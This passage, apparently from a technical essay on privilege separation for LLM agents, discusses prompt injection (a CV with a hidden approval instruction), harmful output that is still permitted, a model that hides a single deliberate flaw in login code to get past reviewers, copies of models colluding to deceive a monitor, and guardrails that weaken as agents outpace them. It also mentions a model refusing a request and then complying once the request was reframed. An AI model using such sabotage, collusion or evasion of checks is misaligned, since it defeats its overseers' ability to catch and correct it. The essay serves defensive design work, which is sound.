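| Writer | A patch with a hidden flaw that passes every test | The reviewer stops it, or the gate merges it |
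| Testing software | "Passed" for every patch | The reviewer and the gate's limits still apply |
| Reviewer | "Accept" for every patch | The gate merges only patches that passed the tests and are within its limits |
| Maintainer | Approval of every request | The gate still refuses patches that failed the tests |

The test in the third row has no guaranteed outcome, so the maintainers should run it with many different planted flaws and record the share that the gate merges. That share is the best available estimate of how often a hostile writer could get a flaw merged, although a capable model may hide flaws better than the people who planted these.

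The table omits the gate because the gate is allowed to merge anything. Its worst output would immediately break the second and third requirements, so the only basis for trusting it is careful review of its code and rules.

Some failures are likely to happen together. The reader and the writer may come from the same supplier, and one hostile text may deceive both the writer and the reviewer. The five replaceable components form only ten pairs, so the maintainers can test every pair. For example, if the testing software and the reviewer both approve everything, the main protections left are the patch-extracting program's rules, including its size limit, and the gate's limits on files and number of patches. The maintainers can then see how much damage those rules allow.

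Whenever a replacement breaks a requirement, the component it replaced is trusted for that requirement, even if the design document lists it as untrusted. The maintainers should then either change the design or add the component to the list of trusted components and look for evidence that it deserves the trust. The tests stay current when a model is updated, because they already cover the worst output each model is permitted to produce. They go out of date when a tool, message field or merge rule is added, because that changes the worst permitted output.

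## Where models differ from the software the method was made for

Engineers developed privilege separation for ordinary programs, and some of its protection depends on properties of those programs that language models lack. Good design can limit the damage, but no single step restores all the lost protection.

### Instructions and data arrive as one text

Databases once had a similar problem, and programmers solved it. Websites often build commands in SQL, the standard language for querying databases, from text that visitors type into a form. If a program pastes that text straight into the command, a visitor can type a command of their own and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries, in which the program gives the database a command with a gap in it and supplies the visitor's text separately. As *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band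 Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* explains, this fixes the structure of the command before the text goes in, so the database can only treat the text as data.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection has no equivalent remedy. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C describes a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. The model receives the question and the CV as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments, and predicts what comes next. Training it to favour the recruiter's words, or marking the CV as data, makes the attack harder but doesn't create an enforced boundary between instructions and data. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers can only limit what such a deputy can do, not repair it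 as they could an ordinary confused deputy.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention is impossible when a model represents instructions and data the same way and nothing enforces a boundary between them. The proof leaves open whether a different kind of model could have such a boundary. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) tries to add one by marking data inside the model, separately from the tokens. In its tests, attacks still succeeded only when the developer had told the model to use the data as instructions.

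Developers often have good reason to let outside text change what an agent does. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that is asked to summarise a software issue, reads that the issue depends on another, and summarises both. The user would probably welcome this, although the idea came from a page that strangers can edit. Tool documentation also has to change what an agent does, or it would be useless. Web browsers face a comparable problem when a page loads scripts from other sites. They can check where a script came from and whether it has changed since the site's developer approved it, and they limit what it can reach. An agent usually has no dependable record of where an instruction came from, and nobody decides which outside instructions to allow, as a site's owner does with scripts.

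Even a model that never followed instructions in its data would be open to some attacks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that hostile data could still corrupt the inputs to a tool call, for example by supplying a false account number.

It is best to enforce the separation outside the model, as the dual-model design and labels do. David C passes on a simple rule for this: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A model that reads strangers' e-mail gets only the tools the user would give a stranger. The rule works well for sorting mail but badly for following an installation guide, because there the user wants an outsider's text to direct the agent.

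All this weakens protection against hostile input, but it matters much less if the model itself is at fault, because a model with unwanted aims can act on them without outside instructions.

### Permitted output can still do harm

Provos and colleagues could give OpenSSH's monitor a short list of requests because each had a definite test. The monitor checks whether a password is correct or whether a request for a signature comes at the permitted stage. It never has to decide whether a request is wise. A model that drafts contracts can leave out the clause that limits the client's liability even if it has permission to edit only that one document. Ball and colleagues give the example of a business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending that the company exclude certain kinds of client. They argue that in some situations nobody can judge how harmful an action is without carrying it out.

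Part of the difficulty is that designers may apply rules at the wrong level. A browser agent acts through clicks and keystrokes, and a rule about clicks can't distinguish posting a comment from deleting a project. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a system that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites, where the two actions look different. The gate can then recognise a comment, but it still can't detect bad advice in it.

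Accurate advice can also be harmful, depending on who receives it. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 for ways to make a coworker unhappy, and it refused. When they said they expected a coworker to do this to them and wanted to be prepared, it listed the tactics.

They use a small game to show why this is hard to avoid. A treasure worth 1 is equally likely to be in either of two places. A defender and an attacker each choose one place to search. If only one of them picks the right place, that player gets the whole treasure. Otherwise, they get half each.

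- With no advice, each player expects 1/2.
- If only the defender learns where the treasure is, the defender takes all of it half the time and shares it the other half. The defender's expected share is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4.
- If both learn where it is, they both go there, and each gets 1/2 again.

Public advice therefore doesn't help the defender. Mattsson and colleagues also prove a more general result for a large class of games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They assume that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, and certain others. If both sides then receive the same advice, and it always lets the defender find their best strategy, it always lets the attacker find theirs too. In some other games, revealing carefully chosen parts of the information helps only the defender.

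The third condition suggests a remedy that suits privilege separation. Trusted software outside the model can verify who is asking, which the model can't do itself. A company could, for instance, let only its security team see a list of flaws in its products. This helps against dishonest users, but not against a harmful flaw in the advice itself.

A more ambitious answer is to let a system act only on machine-checked guarantees. These proposals have three parts: a mathematical description of the world that the action affects, a specification of what counts as acceptable, and a checker that confirms a proof that the action meets the specification. An untrusted model can write both the plan and the proof. For a railway timetable, the description would cover the tracks and the trains' speeds, and the specification would forbid two trains from occupying the same section of track. The model could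 also guide a search for the best timetable. With a suitable search method, bad guidance slows the search but can't make it accept an unsafe result.

This extends proof-carrying code from programs to their effects on the world, so the description of the world becomes part of the trusted computing base. If a description of a railway leaves out signal failures, the proof doesn't cover them. Engineers can describe railways fairly well, but nobody can yet specify a fair contract or sound medical advice in this way. For now, these guarantees suit narrow tasks with measurable results.

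A model can do harm through output it is allowed to produce, which weakens protection against both threats. An outsider's text can influence what a model writes, and a model with unwanted aims can write something harmful on its own.

### Errors that are not accidents

The estimate that two thirds of OpenSSH's future programming errors would be harmless depended on errors being spread fairly evenly over the code. Attackers choose which errors to exploit, but they normally don't choose where programmers make them. Models' errors, however, can be systematic. A model that misreads an unusual date format may misread it every time, and so will every copy of that model. A model with aims of its own could also choose where to fail.

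A hypothetical example shows how much this choice matters. Suppose a model writes 10,000 patches, 100 of them for the login code. If 1 percent of its patches are faulty and the faults fall at random, about one of the 100 faulty patches will affect logins. A dishonest model could write 9,999 good patches and put a single flaw in the login code. An owner comparing error rates would pick the dishonest model because its rate is 100 times lower, even though it would do as much damage to logins as the first model.

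Path restrictions and narrow credentials still work here, because they apply wherever the model fails, even if it fails selectively. The rule in the bug-fixing pipeline that sends every login patch to a person also still works. But the maintainers have to identify the sensitive places in advance, and a capable model might find one they missed.

Another response is to build a checker that has no aims. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a model called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals. As a guardrail for an agent, it would work like this:

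1. It considers the plausible interpretations of a safety rule.
2. It estimates the probability that the agent's proposed action would violate at least one of them.
3. If the probability is above a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

Considering several interpretations helps with vague rules. If a company tells its agent not to "harm customers", deleting the accounts of people who haven't logged in for years is harmful on some readings and harmless on others. The guardrail would count the harmful readings instead of using only the most convenient one.

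*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains how training might produce such a model. The training data would keep "someone claimed X" separate from "X is true", so that the model learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training would also never reward the model for the consequences of its answers. Developers also couldn't choose between versions by comparing their errors after release, because a model can make its predictions come true by influencing events.

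Their safety argument turns on the difference between accidental and coordinated errors. Suppose a harmful plan has ten steps, and the guardrail wrongly approves each with an independent probability of 1 in 10. The chance that it approves all ten is 1 in 10 billion. A plan like this is therefore likely to succeed only if the guardrail's errors fit together. Bengio and colleagues argue that models with such errors are rare at every level of accuracy, and that training gives no direct push towards them. They derive the bound

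P(training produces a dangerous model) ≤ C × R.

Among the models that training might start from, R is the largest share that is dangerous at any level of accuracy. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

These two values are illustrative, because the paper argues that C × R is small but doesn't measure it. The method for labelling the training data exists only as a list of requirements. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions.

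The argument also doesn't cover prompt injection, unintentional mistakes or groups of such models working together, all of which a pipeline has to withstand. A single mistaken approval can be enough to send a fraudulent payment, even if coordinated errors are rare. An agent that can propose many plans may also search for one that the guardrail misjudges, and so exploit the guardrail's accidental errors. Bengio and colleagues said in 2025 that more research was needed on whether the guardrail could guarantee safety, especially if the agent hides its goals.

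Systematic errors weaken protection against hostile input because an attacker who finds one can use it against every copy of the model. A model may also choose to fail, in which case the threat comes from the model itself. Such failures are harder to measure than systematic errors.

### Models that fail or cooperate together

Unix processes don't cooperate unless programmed to, and an attacker who controls one must still find a way to attack another. Two copies of a language model give less protection, because a text that deceives one will probably deceive both. Even models from different developers often make the same mistakes. Copies would probably also share any unwanted aims, and they might cooperate without exchanging messages, since each could predict what the other would do.

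In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that designers can prevent such cooperation, even among systems much more capable than people. A later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, restates the argument and proposes dividing large tasks among many systems. Some compete to propose plans, and others look for problems in those plans. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry out its steps, and other systems monitor the work and report back. The first two columns of the table list the conditions that Drexler says favour cooperation and those that hinder it. The third column applies them to the bug-fixing pipeline from the worked design.

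| Makes cooperation easier | Makes it harder | In the bug-fixing pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Weak: one writer and one reviewer |
| Some can refuse without spoiling the plan | One refusal spoils the plan | Good: the reviewer can stop any patch |
| Similar histories and aims | Different histories, opposed aims | Fair: the reviewer is older and from another supplier |
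| Free communication | Few, narrow channels | Fair: the reviewer sees the patch without its comments |
| Repeated decisions with visible results | Single decisions with little visible | Weak: merged patches stay in the code, where later runs can read them |
| Everyone knows the situation | Participants lack this knowledge | Weak if the project publishes its pipeline |

Critics reply that different goals are not enough to stop very capable systems from colluding. If two models have incompatible goals, each might assign a value of 1 to achieving its own goal and 0 to either being shut down or the other model winning. If they deceive their overseer together and then toss a coin for the outcome, each has an expected value of 0.5, which is better than being shut down. Rivalry alone therefore gives neither a reason to expose the other. A model would have a reason to report its partner if it could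 expect more than 0.5 from doing so, but designers don't know how to set a model's goals that precisely.

Several of Drexler's conditions are also hard to meet. Developers train most models on much of the same public text, so it is hard to keep the models ignorant of one another. Models that work over the internet may find channels their designers overlooked. Adding participants helps prevent collusion only when the plan needs all of them. If a plan needs just three conspirators, they are easier to find among fifty models than among five.

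These objections don't refute Drexler's claim that some arrangements can resist cooperation, but each designer still has to show that a particular pipeline is one of them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* relies on elementary game theory and a comparison with human organisations, and reports no experiments. Its argument gives the least support to the most common arrangement, in which one model does the work and a single other model checks it. A cautious designer would count copies of one model as a single component, as in the tests that replace two components at once, and would put at least one check in ordinary software, which can't cooperate with anything.

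Shared mistakes weaken protection against both threats, while cooperation matters only if the models themselves have unwanted aims.

### The most capable part is the untrusted part

OpenSSH's developers could move work out of the privileged process without users noticing any loss. In a pipeline built around a strong untrusted model, however, each limit may make the model less useful for the work its owner chose it to do, which nothing trusted can do as well. When Jacob and colleagues replaced bug reports with short typed messages, for example, their agent fixed about a third fewer bugs.

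Christodorescu and colleagues observe that every policy for an agent has to balance least privilege against the access that helps the agent perform. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers less agentic designs, including Scientist AI, but predicts that economic and practical pressure will reduce human oversight and push developers towards autonomous agents. A team that adopts a strict pipeline may therefore loosen it gradually, through exceptions that each look reasonable.

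The same tension affects guardrail models. Ball and colleagues describe it as a dilemma for Scientist AI. If the guardrail is weaker than the agent, some harmful requests will get past it. If it is equally capable, it probably costs about as much to run, and its owner could use it for the work instead of the untrusted agent.

Bengio and colleagues could accept much of the second half of the dilemma. They would prefer people to use Scientist AI instead of agents for tasks such as research, and they offer the guardrail in case society builds powerful agents anyway. Predicting what an action will do also differs from carrying out a long project, so a good predictor might still be a poor substitute for an agent. The first half is harder to answer, because developers would have to improve the guardrail as fast as the agents, which get better every few months, and nobody has yet shown that the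 new training method can match the usual one.

A new worker model can also widen the gap between worker and checker, even if the checker hasn't changed. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 of 100 flaws that the current writer has hidden in patches, and the owner then installs a stronger writer that hides flaws better. If the reviewer now catches only 50 of 100, it misses 50 instead of 20, and the owner could not learn this from tests run with the old writer.

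The best defences are checks that don't rely on judgement, such as Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication or a gate that withholds a credential, because their strength doesn't depend on the gap in capability between the model and its checker. An owner can also use the previous model as the checker once it has a long enough track record, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

For work that only judgement can assess, the owner should compare the restricted strong model with a weaker model that needs fewer restrictions. If the strong model fixes 45 percent of bugs working from a typed message, and a weaker one that the owner has more reason to trust fixes 50 percent working from the full report, the strong model isn't worth its risks. The comparison must use the same threat model for both, since a weak model that reads the full report is still exposed to any hostile text in it. Sometimes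 neither option will be acceptable. David C advises that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not be a good use for a language model.

The gap in ability mainly weakens protection against the model itself, because hostile text doesn't become harder to isolate as the model improves. The pressure to relax limits weakens protection against both the model and outsiders, since either can exploit an exception made to increase usefulness.
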